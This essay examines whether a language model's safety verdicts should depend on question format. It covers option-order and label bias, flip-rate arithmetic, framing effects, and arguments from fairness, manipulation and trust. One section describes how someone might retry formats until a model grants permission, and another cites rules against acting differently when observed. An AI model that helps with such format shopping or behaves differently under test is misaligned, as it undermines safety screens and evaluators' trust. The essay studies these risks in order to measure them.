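# Should an AI Model's Safety Verdict Depend on the Format of the Question?

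## Safety verdicts and the formats in which they are asked for

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to behave as an assistant and to refuse some requests. Such models now make many decisions about what is acceptable. They help with requests or refuse them, users ask them whether a plan is wrong, and companies use them to screen text written by people or other models. A safety verdict is a model's decision about whether an action, request or text is acceptable, given as an answer, a refusal or a rating.

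The format of a question includes its wording, the order of the possible answers, the symbols that label them, any examples that come first, and the form the reply must take. The case being judged is not part of the format, so an experimenter can change the format and keep the case the same. When they do, the verdict often changes too.

### Three kinds of verdict

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to handle its messages. The assistant can see from a patient's file that he or she drives a forklift in a warehouse and was recently diagnosed with epilepsy. The patient has not told the employer. May the assistant tell the employer, to prevent an accident at work? Medical confidentiality is a reason not to, but the safety of the patient and the co-workers is a reason to do so. Reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

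A model can give a verdict on this case by refusing or helping. When a doctor at the clinic instructs it to write to the employer, it may write the letter, decline, or write something vague and full of warnings. It can also give a verdict when somebody asks it whether such a letter would be acceptable. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts of this sort in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* by writing 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically defensible recommendations, and having models choose between them. A second model can also be asked to rate the exchange after the letter has gone out. A typical rating prompt, from *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), asks for the single word SAFE or HARMFUL. Under its rules, a refusal is safe, and usable help with a harmful request is harmful however many disclaimers surround it.

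The three do not always agree. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) presents the same scenarios to models either as a judgment, ALLOW or BLOCK, or as a choice of what to do next with the available software tools. In some scenarios, a model labels an action BLOCK but still favours it when choosing what to do. Interventions inside the network that strongly changed the judgment changed the choice of action much less. A finding about how format affects answers to moral questions may therefore not apply to refusals.

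### One case in five formats

The clinic's question can take at least these forms:

| Format | Question | Reply that means "may not tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | May the clinic's assistant tell the patient's employer about the diagnosis to prevent an accident at work? Answer yes or no. | No |
| Negated question | Would it be wrong for the clinic's assistant to tell the patient's employer about the diagnosis to prevent an accident at work? Answer yes or no. | Yes |
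| A/B choice | Which is right? A: The assistant may tell the employer. B: The assistant may not tell the employer. | B |
| Reversed choice | Which is right? A: The assistant may not tell the employer. B: The assistant may tell the employer. | A |
| Free question | What should the clinic's assistant do about the patient's employer? | Any reply that advises against telling |

If a model answers "no" to a safety question, it must answer "yes" to the negated question to keep the same verdict. If it answers "no" to both, it has contradicted itself.

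The first four rows are forced choices, in which the model must pick one of the listed answers. The free question allows replies that the others exclude, such as asking the patient for consent or having the doctor raise the matter first, so it is a bigger change than swapping two lines. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found gaps of about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and free-answer versions of the same test items, although the two versions also needed different scoring methods.

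Experimenters also change the option labels, for example by printing 1 and 2 instead of A and B. They add few-shot examples, which are solved cases placed before the question, such as three privacy dilemmas that each end in "no". They also change the framing, which is the wording or viewpoint used to describe the same facts. For example, the assistant "warns" the employer in one version and "discloses a confidential diagnosis" in another, or the patient tells the story instead of the doctor.

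### From a prompt to an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score / *T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The draws depend on a number called the random seed, so a different seed can produce a different answer to the same prompt.

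Suppose that after the yes/no question about the clinic, the token "yes" scores 1.0 and "no" scores 1.4, and ignore all other tokens. At temperature 1, "no" has a probability of about 60%, so roughly four in ten runs would permit the disclosure. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "no" rises to 69%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so every reply is "no". The verdict is no firmer than before, because the margin between the scores is still 0.4. A change of format that adds 0.5 to the score for "yes" would reverse every reply at temperature 0.

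Researchers can get a model's verdict by comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token, or by letting the model write an answer and reading it. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods and found the written answers steadier in models trained to follow instructions. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The same process still produces the final "yes" or "no", but it now follows a discussion of the case, which plausibly makes the format matter less.

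### Why a letter or a word can have a pull of its own

This procedure does not guarantee that the score of "yes" or "A" reflects only the case. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, two short reviews labelled Negative and Positive, followed by the string "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would have given each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Zhao and colleagues traced such biases to the model's tendency to favour labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that appeared near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. When it sorted entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

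The letters that label the options can also bias a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 exam questions in which each of the letters A to D was correct 250 times. LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Because A normally comes first, the letter or its position could be responsible, so the team tested the two separately. Shuffling the letters for GPT-3.5, so that the first option might be labelled B, barely changed the imbalance between letters (from 5.5 to 5.1 on their measure). Removing the letters and asking for the option's text cut it to 1.0. Most of GPT-3.5's bias therefore came from the letters, but other models, including LLaMA-30B, still showed a marked position effect, meaning that an option's place in the list influenced whether they chose it.

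Zheng and colleagues find that the probability of a model choosing a letter is proportional to its leaning toward that letter times its leaning toward the content behind it. To use invented numbers for the clinic case, suppose the model leans 55 to 45 toward "may not tell" and 60 to 40 toward the letter A. When A means "may tell", A gets 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 and B gets 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. When the options are reversed, A gets 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 and B gets 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. A is the more likely reply both times, which permits the disclosure in the first version and forbids it in the second. Had the content leaned 80 to 20, "may not tell" would have won in both versions, so on this account format decides only the close cases.

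### Flip rate and noise floor

The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when the format changes. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because the model draws tokens at random. The noise floor measures this as the share of cases whose verdict changes when the identical question is repeated.

Suppose a tester has 200 dilemmas like the clinic's. Asking each one twice as an A/B choice gives 8 changed verdicts, a noise floor of 4%. Asking each one twice in the reversed order gives 12, or 6%. Comparing one A/B run with one reversed run gives 30, a flip rate of 15%. The two noise floors average 5%, so the flip rate is 10 percentage points higher than chance would produce, or about 20 of the 200 cases.

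Averaging the two floors, the rates at which repeated runs in the same format disagree, makes the excess flip rate depend only on the difference between formats. For a given case, let *p* be the probability that the model forbids the disclosure in one format and *q* the probability in the other, and let the runs be independent. Two runs in the first format disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two runs in the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and one run from each with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The third probability minus the average of the first two is (*p* − *q*)². If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, the flip rate is 42%, the average floor is 33%, and the excess is 9 points. A 30-point difference in the probability of forbidding the disclosure therefore adds only 9 points of flips, so a small excess is weak evidence of a small effect. Subtracting only the second format's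 floor, which is 48%, would give −6 points.

Averages over a whole test can hide flips on individual items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a social-bias test in which the model could answer or say that the answer was unknown. Using one option order instead of averaging over three misstated the overall rate of "unknown" by only 0.21 points. But the model switched between an answer and "unknown" on 7.8% of the items as the options rotated, and these switches mostly cancelled out in the overall rate.

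How often a model changes its answer when the same question is repeated depends a good deal on the model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), identical moral questions asked again days or weeks later got the same answer 97.5% of the time from Claude Haiku, 98.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% from a model the paper calls Luna. A 12% flip rate between formats would therefore be a clear format effect in either Claude model, but within the ordinary variation for Luna. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar check on average choice rates. Repeating the same questions moved those rates by 1.1 to 2.5 points on three sets of dilemmas, while adding one sentence meant to influence the model moved them by 12 to 18 points.

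*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) is the most detailed study of noise in refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model classified the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one classification.

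Treating that as a noise floor in the sense above would exaggerate the noise. A prompt with 19 refusals and one partial answer counts as a flip, although two runs picked at random from those 20 would differ only one time in ten. The 20 runs also mix temperatures. When only the five seeds varied, 5 to 12% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and about 13 to 24% at temperature 1. The average flip rate also depends on scoring. It falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as full help.

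Some of the instability remains after all these corrections, and it varies with the subject of the request. On Llama, 89% of copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's measure (fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed), but none of the self-harm requests were. Verdicts flipped even at temperature 0, where there should be no random draw left. Larsen attributes these flips to tiny rounding differences when graphics chips process many requests at once. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 therefore still has to measure how often verdicts change between identical runs.

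Larger models may well be more consistent. Chandak and colleagues put each of their dilemmas to twelve frontier models ten times at temperature 1. On 82% of the dilemmas, the median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. However, they were testing answers to moral questions, while Larsen was testing refusals.

### Format and accuracy, from 2021 to 2026

Early research on format measured accuracy on questions with known answers. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues raised a small version of GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4% by reordering the four solved examples that came before each review. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details such as spacing, separators, capital letters and numbering on 53 tasks. The median gap between the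 best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and the largest they report was 76. Neither bigger models nor more examples eliminated these gaps. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when Zheng and colleagues moved all the correct answers to option A, but 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

The effect persists in newer models, but unevenly. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that the most damaging typing or spacing error lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points across six multiple-choice tests, and lowered GPT-5's, on its minimal reasoning setting, by 9.3. They ran each version once, so part of this is noise. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models the same instruction in plain and roundabout wording, such as to answer in exactly eight words or to avoid any number of words other than eight. Across eleven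 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, compliance was 49.5% with the plain wording, 49.2% on a second run of the plain wording, and 28.9% with the roundabout wording.

However, Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer choices for 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. For six strong models that reason before answering, this changed whether the answer was right on only 0.5 to 6.2% of questions. For two small models, it did so on 25 to 30%, about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which Ku interprets as noise rather than a preference for any answer position. *The Format Tax* (2026) likewise finds that requiring a particular output format lowers accuracy in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but hardly lowers it in most recent closed models.

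Ku's study tested GPT-5 with full reasoning, while *Brittlebench* tested it with very little. That probably explains some of the disagreement, along with the difference between a typing error and a reordered list. But a law school question also has an answer that a model can work out, after which the labels hardly matter, whereas the clinic's question has no such answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 7 to 8% of verdicts on everyday personal conflicts flipped after trivial edits and 21 to 27% after a shift of perspective.

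## The case that the verdict should stay the same

It is natural to see these flips as mistakes. If the clinic's assistant may not tell the employer about the diagnosis, the order of the answer options should not change that. Format invariance requires a model to give the same verdict on the same case when the formats differ only in ways irrelevant to the case. It can be hard to decide which differences are relevant, but swapping options A and B clearly doesn't change what a clinic owes its patients.

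### Description invariance and the disease problem

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has an older version of this demand. Description invariance is the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on how they are described. The economist Kenneth Arrow called it extensionality. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1986 that it is essential to a theory of rational choice, even though people regularly violate it.

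Tversky and Kahneman's best-known evidence is the disease problem. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 people read the programmes' outcomes as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them as deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
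|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two rows describe the same pair of programmes. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a reasonable person could choose either. But support for the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

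Let X be the certain programme, Y the risky one, and *u* the value a person places on each. Preferring X under the first wording requires *u*(X) > *u*(Y), and preferring Y under the second requires *u*(Y) > *u*(X). The pair of preferences looks irrational because no values satisfy both. Tversky and Kahneman compare the effect to visual perspective. One mountain may look taller than its neighbour from one spot and shorter from another, but a viewer who notices this knows that one impression is wrong.

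Choosing by how the options are described can also lose people money. In another problem from the same paper, people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined gambles, everybody picked the better one.

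The argument about preferences also applies to safety verdicts. If a case has a right answer, a model that permits the action in one format and forbids it in another is wrong at least once. In the earlier example of 200 dilemmas, if the verdict changed between two formats on 30 of them, at least 30 of the 400 verdicts (7.5%) would be wrong. The tester would know this without knowing any of the right answers.

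But the clinic's case may not have one right answer. If both verdicts are defensible, neither is an error by itself, so anyone who argues that the verdict should stay the same needs to explain what is wrong with giving both.

### The right verdict for the right reasons

One answer is that the model's reasons did not determine its verdict. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model might advise the clinic to keep the diagnosis confidential because it weighed the patient's trust against the risk of an accident, or because texts about diagnoses and employers usually end with that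 advice. A tester who sees only one reply cannot tell which happened.

Changing a question's format helps to show whether something irrelevant affected the verdict. If only the relevant considerations determine the verdict, it should stay the same under any change that leaves those considerations intact. So if swapping two options reliably reverses the verdict, something irrelevant affected it. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence that nothing irrelevant had an effect, because a strong enough leaning toward one verdict can hide a bias toward the letter A.

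UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, describes the team's proposed tests. Testers should write new questions, because the standard dilemmas and commentary on them are already in models' training data. They should present each scenario in several wordings and formats, since the team cites a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. They should also vary the details of each scenario, both morally relevant and irrelevant ones. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

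In the clinic case, a tester could change the patient's job from driving a forklift to working at a desk. That would remove most of the danger to co-workers and much of the reason to tell the employer. A model that always answers "may not tell" would pass every test of format invariance, but it would never respond to a change like this one. Under the proposal, verdicts should therefore change with the relevant details and otherwise stay the same. May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

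There is some evidence that models struggle to pick out what is relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with non-expert humans and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the non-experts on the usual short vignettes, but several did significantly worse than humans at identifying the relevant features when these were mixed with irrelevant details. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

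Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), give a reason to care about consistency even when there is no right answer to check against. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with some reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers. They think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would rather ask of a model what people in a pluralistic society ask of each other:

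- its verdicts fall within an acceptable range;
- it can justify them with adequate reasons;
- it is consistent across morally similar situations;
- when it makes mistakes, they are reasonable ones.

A model whose verdict stays the same when the question's format changes is easier to cooperate with, because people can predict how it will respond to different moral reasons. Only 28 of the 69 papers tested consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions. None tested whether the reasons a model gave produced its verdict.

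On this account, a model's justification is worth something only if the model would treat the same reasons as binding in similar cases. If it forbids the disclosure because the patient has not consented, that reason still applies when the options are reversed. If it then permits the disclosure, the lack of consent did not decide the first verdict, and the justification it gave is worth nothing, even though both verdicts may be defensible.

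Snoswell and colleagues also want models to be steerable, so that a user or community can direct them toward a different ethical framework within reasonable bounds. This is compatible with format invariance, because steering changes the standard deliberately, whereas nobody chose the standard that results from listing "may tell" first. If a hospital openly instructs its assistant to give more weight to public safety, it has changed the standard for the verdict, and people can ask the hospital to defend that choice.

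### Fairness

The remaining arguments concern what happens to people when verdicts depend on format. One is about equal treatment:

1. Two people with the same case should get the same verdict unless some relevant difference separates them.
2. The order or labels of the options in somebody's software are not a relevant difference between people.
3. So two people with the same case should get the same verdict whatever the order or labels.

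Two clinics might use software that asks the same model whether they may tell a patient's employer about the patient's epilepsy. The first clinic's software lists "may tell" before "may not tell", and the second's reverses the order. If the model is biased toward the first option, the first patient's employer learns about the epilepsy and the second's does not, and the first clinic has no explanation to offer its patient.

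OpenAI has written a similar principle into its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) asked the assistant to uphold fairness by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". In its example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem for grading twice, first under the name Mike and then under the name Maria. If Mike's proof gets 5 out of 5, giving Maria's a 4.5 is a violation. The same reasoning applies to the format of a question.

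This argument also counts against random variation, because if the model gives different verdicts when the same question is repeated, two patients can be treated differently even though their clinics use the same format. A defender of invariance can accept this and still think format effects are worse, since a fixed option order disadvantages the same clinic's patients every time, while random variation affects all patients alike.

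### Manipulation

The next argument is about people who want a particular verdict:

1. The person who wants permission often decides how to put the question.
2. If the verdict depends on the format, that person can try formats until one of them produces permission.
3. A safety verdict is supposed to restrain people who want permission for something they should not do.
4. So a verdict that depends on the format fails at its job when it is most needed.

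Even if the verdict depends only slightly on format, somebody may be able to get permission by trying several formats. If each format has a 10% chance of producing permission, independently of the others, somebody who tries ten succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The results for real formats are not independent, and if the model leans heavily toward refusal, reordering the options may never help. Somebody could also exploit random variation by asking the identical question ten times. But somebody who finds a format that works can reuse it and share it.

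OpenAI's 2025 document has a related rule that the assistant should not let a user's message change how it interprets its higher-level principles, whether the message contains a command, a moral appeal or a clever piece of logic. If a user's arguments should not change how the assistant reads its principles, it would be odd for the user's choice of option labels to do so.

The argument from manipulation alone does not establish that the verdict should stay the same across formats. A developer could stop people from trying different formats until the model accepts a request by having the model judge the request in many formats and refuse if any of them produces a refusal. But the model would then refuse many harmless requests, and it would be easier to manipulate for anyone who wants a refusal, such as a person trying to get a rival's posts removed by an automated screen. The fairness argument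 is also needed, because it counts against wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

### Trust

The last of these arguments concerns evidence:

1. Developers test a model in a limited number of formats, and people then use it in many others.
2. A test justifies trust in the model's later verdicts only if the results carry over to the formats that people use.
3. So if verdicts depend on format, developers must either make them steady or test every format in which people will rely on them.

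Testing every format is impractical, since three wordings, two option orders, four sets of labels and five sets of examples already make 120 combinations. Gringras found gaps between multiple-choice and free-answer versions, which suggests that the problem arises in practice. Haas and colleagues likewise regard competence as critical for predicting what models will do, because nobody can test every situation in advance.

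Careful test design does not remove the difficulty. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes how it measures compliance with the Model Spec. At least one researcher reviewed every prompt for realism, and the team checked that its scoring rubrics agreed with human labels on sample responses. These are good checks on whether the test scores a response correctly, but they do not show whether the model would respond the same way if someone put the prompt differently.

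Trust requires predictability, which is a weaker condition than giving the same verdict in every format. If a model were always 10 points more permissive in free answers than in multiple choice, a developer could correct for that. But the correction would work only for averages, so it would not tell the clinic whether the verdict on its own patient was one of those that changed.

### A value as a settled disposition

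Another argument concerns what it means to have a value. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that writing something grammatical by chance or with someone else's help does not make a person a grammarian. He thinks virtue is similar. To act justly in the full sense, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. The distinction between moral performance and moral competence is closely related.

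On this view, valuing confidentiality means having a settled disposition to protect it when it is at stake. We would say that someone who keeps secrets when asked in writing but reveals them over the telephone does not value confidentiality very much. Similarly, if a model protects the patient only when "may not tell" is option A, then "it values confidentiality" is a poor description of the model and an even worse guide to what it will do next.

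A settled disposition can still yield to the right kind of reason. For example, a person who values confidentiality may break it to prevent a death. If developers want to describe a model as having a value, its verdicts should be as steady as that description implies, whether or not language models have characters. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that even humans have such steady characters. If they are right, the standard may be too high for anybody.

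### What developers ask of their models

Developers describe their models in this way to different degrees. In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. Anthropic also allows Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while keeping its underlying values constant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action.

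OpenAI's document nevertheless includes a consistency requirement. The company introduced the current version on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", including in tasks that look like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. Mowshowitz finds it strange that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action ought to count as well. The 2025 version gave a rationale that is essentially the argument from trust: "Consistency across training, evaluation, and deployment ensures reliable model behavior".

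None of these passages about tests and real use mentions the order of options. But it is a fairly short inference that a company that wants the same behaviour in a test and in a clinic should also want the same behaviour under A/B and B/A. A multiple-choice test differs from a doctor's request in format as well as stakes, so a model whose verdicts depend on format will often behave differently in tests and in use, even if it never detects that it is being tested.

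One example in the 2025 Model Spec counts against requiring the same verdict in every format. By default, the assistant was to present the relevant considerations on contested moral questions without taking a side. If a user insisted that it pick one, the approved reply was that it was flipping an imaginary coin, which landed on "yes". Coin flips vary, so a model that followed this example would often change its answer in forced choices on contested questions, and the changes would show only that it had declined to form a view. Requiring the same verdict makes most sense where a model does take a side, or where its answer decides what happens to somebody.

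### Steady and wrong

One objection is that a consistent verdict may still be wrong. A model that refuses every request has a flip rate of zero, as does one that always helps or one that confidently applies a bad principle. Training a model to give consistent verdicts can even strengthen its existing faults.

Defenders of invariance can reply that it is necessary for holding a value, and that nobody has claimed it is sufficient. If a model values confidentiality, its verdicts will stay the same when the option labels change, but they could also stay the same in a model that doesn't value confidentiality or anything else worth valuing. This is why Haas and colleagues want tests in which the relevant details change too, and why Snoswell and colleagues list consistency alongside acceptable verdicts and adequate reasons.

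I think this reply is correct, but it concedes something important about how to use flip rates.

Suppose two models judge cases that have a right answer, and each case is asked in two formats. The first model is wrong in both formats on 20% of the cases, so its flip rate is zero and 20% of its verdicts are wrong. The second is wrong in only one format on 20% of the cases, so its flip rate is 20% but only 10% of its verdicts are wrong. Someone choosing between them on this information alone should probably choose the second, even though it is less consistent.

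Consistent errors are at least easier to find. If a model gives the same wrong verdict in every format, a single test in any format will expose it, and the developer can check whether a correction worked. A test can miss an error that appears only when the options come in a certain order, and that error can then turn up later in the clinic.

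## The case that format can be a good reason to change the verdict

People usually choose the form of a question for a reason, so a listener can often infer from it who is asking, why, and what they will do with the answer. If these things matter to the verdict, a model that ignores format is discarding evidence. Someone who holds this view can agree that only relevant differences should change a verdict, but deny that format is always irrelevant.

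Suppose the clinic's assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that telling the employer is justified. A doctor asks about it in a chat and will think the matter over before acting, so a mistaken "yes" is about as bad as a mistaken "no". If the harm from either mistake counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.3 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no". Now suppose the question comes from a program that accepts only a one-word answer and sends the letter as soon as it gets a "yes". Nobody will check the answer or be able to take the letter back, so a mistaken "yes" is perhaps three times as bad. The expected harm of "yes" rises to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and "no" becomes the better answer. The patient and the model's confidence that disclosure is justified haven't changed, but the consequences of a "yes" have, and the demand for one word may be the model's only clue to that change.

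### What speakers convey by their choice of words

Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes how listeners draw such conclusions. A conversational implicature is what a speaker conveys without stating. Listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which means trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and attendance regular. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because a teacher with something better to report would have reported it. Similarly, a doctor who asks whether it would be *wrong* to tell the employer has probably thought of an objection.

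Sher and McKenzie (2006) applied this kind of reasoning to framing in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the listener's decision from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Sher and McKenzie argue that rationality requires the same response to both descriptions only when they are information equivalent. A listener who is told that 80% of patients survive a treatment also learns that the speaker chose to describe it that way.

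In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment on how speakers make this choice. People rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that the rarer colour could come up often. When each colour came up three times, 83% of the people with one black side reported the result as black three times out of six, compared with 36% of those with five black sides. Speakers tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they would have expected.

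A listener who has not seen the die can use this to judge which colour is rare. Suppose they first think black is equally likely to be the rare or the common colour. If they hear "black three times out of six", the probability that black is rare rises to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If they instead hear "white three times out of six", it falls to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but a rational listener should react to them differently.

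Listeners seem to pick up these cues. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, had them pour half the water from one into the other, and asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one, and questionnaires suggested that they didn't know what the experiment was about. A speaker's wording can also reveal an opinion. People who had read about a brilliant research team were much more likely to report its record as a success rate than people who had read about an incompetent team with the same record. So a patient who hears a doctor give a treatment's death rate rather than its survival rate has some reason to think the treatment is worse than usual.

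It is less clear whether this explains the disease problem from the previous section. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But the original problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so the explanation works only if those terms convey something that favours one programme. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, consider this unproven.

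McKenzie and colleagues also point out that experimenters assign the wording at random, so it carries no information in the experiment. Participants are using a habit that works in conversation, much as people misjudge a flat drawing by using visual cues that work for real objects. The same defence could apply to a language model. When a tester's script swaps two wordings, the swap carries no information, but a model that responds to it may have learned something true about the people who normally use each wording. This defence works only if those people do differ, which a tester would have to check with ordinary users.

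Many people accept this sort of influence when they think about it. In another of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, a doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. Just over half of the participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Reading arguments for or against this view made no significant difference.

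### Valuing one act in two ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), arguing that a frame can rationally change a preference even when it conveys no new facts. He rejects extensionality as a general requirement and defends some framing effects, but not all. In one of his examples, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter before the goddess Artemis will let the Greek fleet sail. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his people, and failing his people to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be rational because people have preferences over outcomes as framed. Each frame brings out something that matters, and someone who could see the act in only one way would understand it less well.

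The clinic's doctor could be in a similar position. She would rather prevent an accident than stay silent, and would rather stay silent than betray a patient, but sending one letter would both prevent an accident and betray a patient.

In *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), Fisher objects that the people in Bermúdez's examples know that both frames describe the same outcome, so it is hard to see why their preferences should be about the frames and not the outcome. The objection that seems hardest to answer is in Francesco Guala's reply, *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations* (2022). Guala thinks Bermúdez confuses preferences with the reasons, desires and emotions that go into them. The doctor has a reason to write the letter and a reason not to. To form a rational preference she must weigh the two coherently,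 and until she does, she has a conflict but no preference. This applies even more strongly to safety verdicts, since a verdict is supposed to result from that weighing. A good assistant should be able to describe the letter both as a warning and as a betrayal, but it does not follow that its verdict should depend on which description the question used.

A weaker position survives Guala's objection. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that description invariance presupposes complete preferences, meaning that a person either prefers one option or is exactly indifferent. Real values are often too vague for that. Suppose the clinic holds that a unit of confidentiality is worth between two and three units of safety, and has never settled on a figure. If the letter would sacrifice one unit of confidentiality, it is justified when it gains more than three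 units of safety and unjustified when it gains less than two. If it gains 2.5, the clinic's values don't settle the matter, so neither choice is an error, even if the decision depends on the wording.

But this shows only that neither verdict is a mistake, not that the wording is a reason to choose one of them. The argument from fairness still applies to patients with borderline cases, and a clinic could treat them alike by picking one rule for such cases and applying it consistently.

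### Philosophers and the order of cases

A similar dispute exists about human moral intuitions. Moral philosophers use their intuitions about invented cases as evidence. To test whether their training protects them from effects of presentation, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics the same cases in different orders in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). In one case, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, someone can save the five by pushing one person into the trolley's path. People who read the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and in a 2015 follow-up study, neither expertise on the topic nor time to reflect reduced the effect on philosophers.

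The first case may give a person a reason to see the second differently. Somebody who has just condemned the pushing may notice that the switch also kills a person who was in no danger. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman later asked the philosophers about general principles, such as whether using somebody's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Their answers still depended on the order in which they had read the cases, although by then they had read all of them, and it is hard to see what they could have learned from the order.

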